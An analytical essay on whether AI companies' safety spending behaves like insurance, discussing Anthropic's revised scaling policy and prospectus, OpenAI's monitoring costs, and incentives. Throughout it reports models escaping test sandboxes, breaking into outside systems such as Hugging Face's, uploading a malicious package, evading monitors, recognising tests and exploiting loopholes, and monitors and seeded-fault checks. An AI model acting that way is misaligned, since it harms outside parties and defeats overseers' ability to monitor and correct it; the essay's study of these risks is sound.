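The combined department also makes one executive, Glaese, responsible for both research progress and safety, and these goals sometimes conflict. Combining them can help when a safer model is also a better product, but to delay a promising model she has to put safety ahead of research progress. At Texas City, managers under pressure to produce repeatedly postponed maintenance, even though many of them knew the refinery was dangerous.

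The Hugging Face incident strengthens the case for a team that looks at all the risks together. It first appeared to be a cybersecurity failure, and OpenAI only later linked it to a more general tendency in its models. If one group is responsible for hacking, another for biological weapons and a third for AI self-improvement, each may see such a tendency as outside its area. Jain oversees all three, which partly answers this concern, but one manager has less time to study how the risks interact than a dedicated team would.

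The incident also gives some support to integration. The model escaped during an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, so the people who design such tests need to work closely with those who build and secure the research environment. A separate team that only reviewed the results afterwards could not have kept the model in its sandbox.

The Superalignment team's main problem was that it depended on research executives for compute and had no way to appeal when they refused. Formal independence would not have solved this, because the team was already separate. An integrated team with a protected budget could be in a stronger position, as could a small separate group that checks the integrated team's work and reports to the board.

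The August pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop some work on a model after merging safety with research. But the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and the new structure was only a month old. It would be more reassuring if the head of safety could obtain a similar pause in a year without an incident, over the objections of the people waiting to release the model.

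## Anthropic's revised safety policy and its share prospectus

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, promised in 2023 to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. This was a condition on further development, whereas OpenAI had pledged an amount of compute. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the promise so that whether it stopped could depend on what its competitors did. That October it filed a prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public.

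### The promise to pause

Anthropic made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a "public commitment" on catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). It defined these risks as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the original commitment as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

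The policy defined levels of capability and set safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. If tests suggested that the next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have had to finish its safeguards before continuing, even if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model.

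In most years, a promise to pause requires little of a company. But if a model approaches a new level before the safeguards are ready, keeping the promise could delay a major product. A company therefore has the most reason to reconsider the promise just when it is about to matter.

### What changed in February 2026

The table compares the original policy with version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

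| Subject | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to control | Risk from Anthropic's own models | Risk from all developers together |
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | No unconditional promise to pause |
| Competitors' behaviour | Makes no difference | Anthropic aims to match stricter industry-wide measures if it is confident that relevant competitors do |
| Standard of safety | Set safeguards for each capability level | A strong argument that the risk is low, with more freedom over the evidence |
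| Future safety work | Safeguards required before the next level | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Accountability | A Responsible Scaling Officer and regular policy updates | Similar governance, plus Risk Reports every three to six months, which Anthropic aims to have outsiders review |

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plan and the recommendation are close for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep or improve its existing protections and expects to meet its recommendation to the industry.

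The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for some of the most dangerous models, those that could automate AI research. The policy defines this as compressing two years of past progress into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model show that even well-funded expert teams are unlikely to steal or misuse it, and that employees up to the chief executive could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of the model's behaviour, but says it cannot alone "make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

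### Anthropic's reason for the change

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe (an invented figure). Pausing would avoid that increase, so it would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from other developers by more than one point, perhaps because they gained customers or lost the benefit of Anthropic's research. If it raised their risk by half a point, the pause would still make everyone safer, although Anthropic would bear most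 of the cost. The policy's introduction makes the argument without estimating either effect.

The best argument for the revision is that a company facing ruin would probably have broken the old promise, or persuaded itself that its safeguards were adequate. Smaller promises that Anthropic can keep might then protect people better. Outsiders can also check some of the new promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal, set in February, of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October.

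That is an improvement on a pledge with no schedule, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. Meeting the goal also doesn't commit the company to hold back a model that fails some other test. Outside review is a stronger check. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the methods behind a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low.

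Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate quoted in the same article, reads the revision as abandoning Anthropic's commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. His reading largely matches Anthropic's text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility, and listed costly safety measures it had taken in the past year, including delaying its Mythos model and accepting strict limits on biological uses of Claude.

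Anthropic has also begun revising the policy more often. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 20 months to May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes new thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Revisions can make a policy stricter or looser, but it is hard for outsiders to hold a company to a threshold that changes every few months.

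If Anthropic believes that only rules for every developer can justify a costly pause, its lobbying is evidence of whether it is sincere, and the record is mixed. It supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, at a time when Amodei says doing so was politically dangerous. But it later shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and Mowshowitz thought the draft wasn't clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

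### Four companies retreat together

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own when their models approached danger limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

The institute, an advocacy group, organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so it was likely to judge a retreat from pause pledges harshly. Its review panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms and information sharing. Such grades involve a lot of judgment and reward disclosure and governance. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that a high score for either doesn't show how a model will behave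 in use.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic first with a C+, the same grade as in the previous winter's index. The overall grade is therefore weak evidence about the broken promise. The finding about the pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new policies, and Anthropic itself explains its change.

The four retreats fit Anthropic's argument that no company wants to pause alone, just as no large American airline now wants to be the only one paying for a fuel hedge. They also show a weakness in conditional promises, because if each company will pause only once it is confident that the others will, none has to go first. The same promises could become useful if a law or an agreement bound all four at once. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system has started to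 erode before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

A run of years without a catastrophe is a poor explanation for Anthropic's retreat from its earlier safety commitments. The company gave competition as its reason, and in the same month it accepted a large commercial loss over a different principle. It refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

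### What the prospectus tells investors about safety

The prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that Anthropic's models increasingly carry out the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. If so, the company's early warnings of danger will become less reliable as its models improve.

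Insurance is unlikely to be a substitute for preventing a catastrophic AI accident. The prospectus warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from one.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, and the share price is likely to reflect their losses rather than other people's. Someone who bought a share for $83 can lose at most $83, whether an accident only bankrupts Anthropic or also kills thousands of people.

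Anthropic treats safety partly as a selling point. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure to investors as consistent with its commitment to "safety and responsibility". In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that building AI safely is a necessity, not "a competitive differentiator", though it can be both. The prospectus also acknowledges that a principle can hurt business, warning that the dispute with the Pentagon could make customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

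Anthropic tells investors that tests may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. It makes these decisions case by case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By this account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company but will not slow down unilaterally. Its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, a capability for which its safety policy offers no guarantee, and it expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails.

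The prospectus gives no prominent figure for safety spending. Mowshowitz's ten main points from the filing include amounts for cash, cash flow and compute commitments but none for safety, although the filing is about 300 pages long and could contain a figure in its details. Any total would also depend on which work counts as safety, the same problem that made OpenAI's 20% pledge so hard to check. Without such a figure, shareholders cannot tell whether safety spending is growing with the company.

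### Whether Anthropic can afford a delay

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised about $92 billion for the company before fees, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reports it already had.

Suppose a 90-day delay to a new model cost Anthropic 25% of its revenue during that time (an invented percentage). Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the delay would cost $4.2 billion, or about 2% of its cash, a loss the company could easily survive.

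Longer or repeated delays would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, more than three times its cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a delay made Anthropic miss such a target, it could lose funding as well as sales. Executives might therefore resist even a short pause that the company could comfortably afford.

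### Who can protect a costly safety decision

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors legal protection if they delay a profitable model, but it doesn't require any particular delay or safety budget. Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the affected public, sue to enforce the balance.

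The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can elect and remove a majority of the board, so they could replace directors who neglected safety, but only if they chose to use that power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in early October 2026. The Trust had therefore chosen three of the six directors in office, and the chief executive could break a tie.

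Anthropic's seven co-founders share control of a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. An activist investor would therefore have less power to force cost cuts than Elliott had when it pressed for them at Southwest. But the share protects the founders' decisions whether or not they favor safety. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which will gain real control only once enough founders have left. CalPERS's hedge ended after its sponsor left. The Trust might prevent a similar reversal at Anthropic once it takes control, if its trustees care about safety as much as the founders did. Mowshowitz doubts this, describing the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

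Outside shareholders have little power to make the company keep the arrangement. To sue to enforce the Trust's agreement, investors must together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year beforehand and keep them throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a stake of that size would probably cost tens of billions of dollars.

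Sharma reports that two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the day-to-day decisions about whether a risk assessment, and the resulting plan to develop or release a model, is adequate. However, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. This requirement makes that argument, which was behind the 2026 revision, harder to use as a routine excuse. The safeguard would be stronger if the policy also gave someone other than the chief executive clear power to stop a release.

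Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that no such structure should leave an AI company to police itself, especially one that is leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly agrees. In September he called for AI companies to slow down together under regulation, and he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Since February, Anthropic's policy has relied more on developers being required to hold back, although no law yet requires every leading developer to do so.

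### Claude's break-ins at outside companies

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

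In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", an error that would be relatively cheap to fix, but it later backed away from that view. In the September report, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a further report, from October, on unintended actions by Claude in tests and inside the company.

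The September diagnosis is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to publish bad news about its main product less than two months before filing its prospectus. It is weaker evidence of generosity than it seems, because the company would have had to warn investors about serious risks anyway, and the owners of the affected systems could have spoken out. Acting on the diagnosis would also cost more than isolating test computers, which a company can do within weeks, because teaching models to stop when the evidence suggests that a task is causing real harm is an unsolved research problem.

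### The interpretability team shortens its horizon

Anthropic's interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model as it works. On 3 December 2026, 13 days after the share sale closed, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would move away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

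Lindsey's explanation is mainly technical. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into readable text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools on its deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

The 18-month limit also suggests urgency. Suppose, in an invented example, that a complete explanation would take five years and be worth 10 units, while an 18-month project would be worth 4, and that either has value only if finished before dangerous models arrive. If the team thinks there is a 30% chance that those models are more than five years away and an 80% chance that they are more than 18 months away, the long project is worth 3 units on average and the short one 3.2.

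With more time, the long project becomes the better choice. If those chances are 60% and 90%, the long project is worth 6 units and the short one 3.6. But if the long project also has only a 50% chance of succeeding, its value falls to 3 and the short project is again worth more. Technical difficulty and urgency can each justify the change, and together they make a strong case for it.

Pressure for visible returns could produce the same decision. A working monitor is easier to show to executives and investors than a partial theory of neural networks, and it may help sell Claude to cautious customers. The timing is a reason to suspect this, but researchers probably began rethinking such a broad programme well before the sale closed. Lindsey was also frank about the tools' limits, which makes the announcement a poor advertisement. Technical judgment and urgency are the better explanations for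 now. Commercial pressure would become a more convincing explanation if the team lost staff or compute, or if it dropped useful monitors because customers would not pay for them.

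## Does AI safety spending behave like insurance with negative carry?

The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to explain by long calm periods, although a calm period is central to the comparison between safety spending and a tail hedge. Applied to AI companies, that comparison becomes an argument with five steps:

1. Safety work costs money every year.
2. Its main payoff comes only in rare catastrophes.
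3. Those catastrophes have not happened, so the years have been quiet.
4. Decision-makers take the quiet as a sign that the spending is wasted.
5. They therefore cut it.

The first step is true. The second is true of only some safety work, and the third is true only if "quiet" means the absence of a catastrophe. There is little evidence for the last two, and competition can lead to the same cuts even if neither is true.

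### A cost that grows with use

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read.

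The 20% is measured against the compute used for monitored inference, not all of OpenAI's compute. If a tenth of the company's compute went to monitored inference, monitoring would add 2% to the total, and if half did, it would add 10%. OpenAI did not disclose the proportion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools, "with significant compute cost", and that part of the cost rises with sales.

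Delay added to the expense. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Experts told Forlini (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the compute used to investigate the intrusion probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the delay, which may have cost far more.

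### Which work pays in ordinary years

Safety work pays off at very different times.

| Type of work | Benefit to the company in an ordinary year | Benefit that appears only in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions and resist misuse | Large: a more reliable product | Some |
| Security and monitoring | Moderate: fewer leaks and break-ins | Large |
| Research on controlling much more capable models | Uncertain: some ideas improve current products | Large |
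| Evaluations for catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Small: mostly information | Large |
| Delaying or withholding a dangerous model | Very small | Nearly all of the value |

A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions and not delete anything by mistake. AI companies would therefore pay for much of the work of training agents to behave this way even if a catastrophe were impossible. That work resembles the part of a refinery's maintenance that prevents everyday breakdowns.

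Evaluations for catastrophic risks, and the delays they cause, come closest to a pure insurance premium. If a company tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and finds that it could not, it has spent money and perhaps weeks without improving the product. But unlike a put option, which leaves its owner with nothing if it expires worthless, an evaluation provides information about the danger straight away, as OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability did. Evaluations can also cause accidents, whereas a pension fund cannot start a crash by buying a put. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems.

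The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that companies protect products better than internal research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not applied all its customer-facing safeguards to the tests. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's normal setup reduced the models' tendency to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

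However, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, so it paid for some protection that customers never saw. A single figure for safety spending can mislead because a company could increase the total every year by spending more on product reliability while cutting the evaluations and delays that most resemble insurance.

### How much of the harm a company counts

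Protection pays for society as a whole when it passes the break-even test, c < p × r × L, in which L is the whole loss. But shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If A is the most a company can lose, protection pays for the company only when

c < p × r × min(L, A),

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company worth $400 billion has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a safety programme would halve that chance. The programme is worth 0.5% × ½ × $5 trillion, or $12.5 billion a year, to society as a whole. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so to them it is worth only 0.5% × ½ × $400 billion, or $1 billion a year. A board that considered only its shareholders would reject the programme at a price of $2 billion a year, although the total benefit is more than six times the price.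 It could do so even with a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk.

The gap narrows as a company becomes more valuable. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. It was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The table applies the same invented programme to companies of different sizes.

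| Most the company can lose | Yearly value of the programme to the company | Share of the total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $1 billion | 8% |
| $965 billion | $2.4 billion | 19% |
| $2 trillion | $5 billion | 40% |
| $5 trillion or more | $12.5 billion | 100% |

A growing company therefore has more reason to pay for safety, unless the harm its models could do grows just as fast. For smaller accidents, where L is less than A, the limit makes no difference. A break-in at another company could cost an AI developer millions of dollars in investigations and lost business, but far less than the developer is worth.

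This calculation is purely financial. Executives and shareholders could also die in a catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason to prevent one, and the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must consider other people's interests. But a company may expect to lose less than A if it would be hard to prove in court that its model caused the harm. Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. It could describe the losses above A, which fall on people who aren't shareholders.

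The comparison with insurance fails for the most extreme catastrophes. A pension fund can collect on a put option because the financial system survives the crash. If an AI catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the economy, nobody would receive a payout.

A company that spends well on safety can still suffer from a rival's failure. Suppose four companies each have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing the $5 trillion catastrophe, for a total of about 2%, and governments would shut down all four after any such event. The total falls only to 1.75% if one company halves its risk, but to 1% if all four do. Each company gains $1 billion a year from its own programme but $4 billion if all four have one. A pension fund's hedge, by contrast, pays out whether or not other funds have bought one.

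### How quiet 2026 was

In 2026 AI did not cause a catastrophe of the kind these programmes guard against, but OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in problematic ways, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Models had escaped from test environments, bypassed safeguards and tried to avoid monitors. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

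The number of incidents is less informative than it looks, because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test where it had no other way to complete the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Most incidents are also not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. Even so, an executive who read these reports could hardly believe that nothing was going wrong.

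*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew the models well feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

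People who speak to a journalist about such fears may be more worried than their colleagues, and the article does not estimate how many employees agree with them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. If either company cut its safety work in these conditions, it would be ignoring warnings, as BP's managers did at Texas City, rather than assuming it was safe because nothing had gone wrong for a long time.

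Earlier years had fewer public incidents, but some of that calm may have been misleading. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to recognize when someone was testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the public may be unprotected when the harm comes.

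### Near misses as feedback and false reassurance

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. An organization can learn much more about the danger from a near miss than from a quiet year. Suppose, using invented figures, that an organization thinks the yearly risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, so its estimate is 3%. One quiet year should hardly change that estimate. Suppose also that a near miss in which an AI model escapes has a 10% yearly chance if the risk is 1% and a 50% chance if the risk is 5%. One such escape should raise the estimate to 4.3%, which justifies spending up to 44% more on protection.

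People often react in the opposite way. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and only a failure made a significant difference. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

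Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people take more risks after a near miss because they have revised their estimates of the risk. They concluded that a near miss makes people feel safer without necessarily changing the probability they assign to failure. An AI company's written risk assessment could therefore stay the same after a near miss while its executives became more willing to take risks.

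*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate a danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. They may become more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

OpenAI reacted in both ways in 2026. In late May, one of its teams noticed models gaining internet access and using a message board, both without authorization. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how important this was. Staff fixed the faults they knew about and resumed testing, and within days the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs. Much of this was a failure to pass on information rather than misplaced confidence, although the quick return to testing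 suggests that people thought they had solved the problem.

After the break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", the company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and put more compute into monitoring. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Astra's hacking ability was certainly another reason. But the July incident also had an outside victim, which disclosed it publicly. If companies respond strongly only when outsiders find out, they will miss many warnings that do less harm.

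Mills reports that some people at OpenAI see the break-in as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe because the company has improved its controls. They could be right, since outside researchers agree that simple fixes would prevent parts of what happened. Other safety researchers doubt that any list of fixes can cover every method a capable model might find.

The number of reported near misses can also fall because people report fewer of them. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied two decades of anomalies on uncrewed NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was weak, and reporting improved when managers put safety ahead of other goals. The number of AI incidents in 2026 may be large partly because companies searched more thoroughly. If the number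 drops in 2027, that could mean models are behaving better or companies are searching less thoroughly.

OpenAI's higher spending after July is consistent with the insurance argument, since demand for flood insurance also jumps after a flood. A better test will be whether OpenAI still pays for the extra monitoring after a year or two without a public incident.

### Competition can cause cuts without a calm period

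Competition makes safety work expensive whether or not anything has gone wrong recently. Suppose the programme that halves each of the four companies' risk is to delay new models. A company that waits alone loses customers to the others, so the delay costs it $3 billion a year for a benefit of $1 billion. If all four wait, the delay costs each of them $500 million a year for a benefit of $4 billion. (These cost figures are also invented.) Each company would still be tempted to break an agreement to wait and win the others' customers, so they would need some way to check on one another.

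The companies in this example know that the risk is 2% and still decline to act alone, without becoming more confident after quiet years. If competition is the main cause of safety cuts, the cuts should happen even in years with many incidents, fall hardest on work that delays products, and become less common when rivals accept the same limits. If quiet years are the main cause, spending should shrink gradually during a calm period and recover after an incident, even if competition hasn't changed.

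Company statements fit the competitive explanation better. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason for revising its promise to pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. Companies have an interest in blaming competitors, since that sounds better than saying they stopped worrying. But their willingness to support joint limits is at least consistent with the reason they give.

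Astra's design is another example of commercial pressure in a year that was far from calm. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method that reduces the compute needed to answer each prompt, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models. It also has the model do part of its reasoning in a form other than ordinary language, which makes that reasoning harder for people to monitor. Fortune published the article about seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public.

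OpenAI was therefore spending more on monitoring while reportedly using a design that could make monitoring less effective. Its detectors also examine the model's internal activity and actions, so OpenAI can still monitor some of what the model does. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. This is encouraging if the monitoring works equally well on both models. But if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's bad behaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it behaved just as badly.

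Competition sometimes encourages safety work. Customers may leave a company whose models leak their data, and researchers may refuse to work for one they consider reckless. These pressures mostly support work that benefits the company in ordinary years or that outsiders can see. They give much less support to an evaluation for a catastrophe that has never happened, or to a release delay that sends customers to a rival.

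### What the spending figures show

The figures on AI safety spending measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024 | 1% to 2% of the company's total, according to people who worked on or with the team | Covers one team, which no longer exists |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% of the inference compute monitored | Share of total compute unknown |
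| Compute for investigating the Hugging Face break-in | $4 million to $15 million | Outside estimate of a single expense |
| Companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 | 12 | Counts documents, not money or staff |

The only rise these figures show is in OpenAI's spending on monitoring after July 2026. They do not show whether total safety spending at the leading AI companies, or its share of their budgets, has risen or fallen. The first two rows are not a trend, because research on future systems and monitoring of current ones are different work and the percentages refer to different totals. The 12 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues counted are evidence that more companies have written plans, but most of these plans are voluntary, and a company can publish one without hiring anybody.

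Safety spending can rise quickly and still shrink as a share of the total. If a company doubles its safety compute while its total compute triples, safety's share falls by a third. AI companies are growing so fast that this could easily happen. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If its safety spending had grown by 30% that quarter, safety spending as a share of revenue would still have fallen by about a tenth.

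Safety spending can fall as a share of revenue without reducing protection. A company does not have to repeat an evaluation for every new customer, so the evaluation's cost can stay the same while sales double. But more capable models may need longer tests and stronger safeguards, in which case a constant budget buys less protection each year. Spending on OpenAI's monitoring rises automatically with the activity it covers. Evaluation teams and research on future models grow only if executives decide to expand them.

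## Budgeting, evaluation and commitment practices that keep safety spending going

Evaluation teams and long-term researchers rarely produce anything a company can sell, and executives can usually cut their budgets without asking anyone outside the company. Better tests can show what this work achieves in a year without a catastrophe, while longer budget periods and commitments to outside parties make the work harder to cut. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from individual cases, and determined managers can get around any of them.

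### A fair benchmark and a written exit rule

Giving a safety programme its own benchmark can protect it from line-item evaluation. CalPERS's crash hedge had no such benchmark. A fair benchmark is the cheapest other way to get the same protection, such as owning fewer shares. The programme may still do worse than that alternative, as simple put options did in MSCI's simulation.

Evaluating prevention also requires comparing results with and without the programme. In a hypothetical case, one monitor catches 80% of an AI model's dangerous actions and a second catches 60%. Together they catch 92% if the second catches 60% of what the first misses, but only 80% if everything it catches is also caught by the first. The second monitor's own catch rate is 60% in both cases, but it is worth paying for only if it catches actions the first one misses.

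A written exit rule guards against outcome bias and hasty cuts by new leaders. When a programme starts, its sponsors record the conditions that would justify ending it. For a crash hedge, these could be a premium above a stated limit or a cheaper alternative. A successor who wants to end the hedge then has to show that a condition has been met or explain why the rule was wrong. Such a rule might not have stopped Meng, who believed he had better alternatives, but he would have had to set out his estimates before the crash.

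Managers can undo an exit rule by rewriting it. Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. A company could make it harder to weaken a rule by announcing the change 90 days before it takes effect, so that directors and outsiders can object while the old rule still applies.

### Seeded faults, drills and audits

Organizations can test a protection by planting problems on purpose, called seeded faults, and checking how many it catches. This provides feedback even in a year without accidents. Suppose testers hide 40 dangerous actions in an AI model's activity records and the monitor catches 30. The detection rate is 75%, with a 95% range of roughly 60% to 86%. If the monitor catches only 18 of 40 the next year, it has very probably become worse.

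Testers could plant similar dangerous actions in the records of OpenAI's Astra and an earlier model to find out whether Astra received fewer flags because it behaves better or because the monitor misses more. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, has a related requirement that companies that sign it test how well their safeguards work, including against deliberate attacks.

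Drills test people and procedures. A company could send a report through its usual channels that resembles the early warnings OpenAI's leaders missed, and time how long someone takes to stop the tests. Audits can check whether staff did the work they recorded, because staff at Texas City often had not.

These checks lose value if managers make them easy or staff know when to expect them. Outside testers can choose the faults and the dates, but they can't be sure an AI model will behave the same way when nobody is testing it.

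### Multi-year budgets and floors that grow

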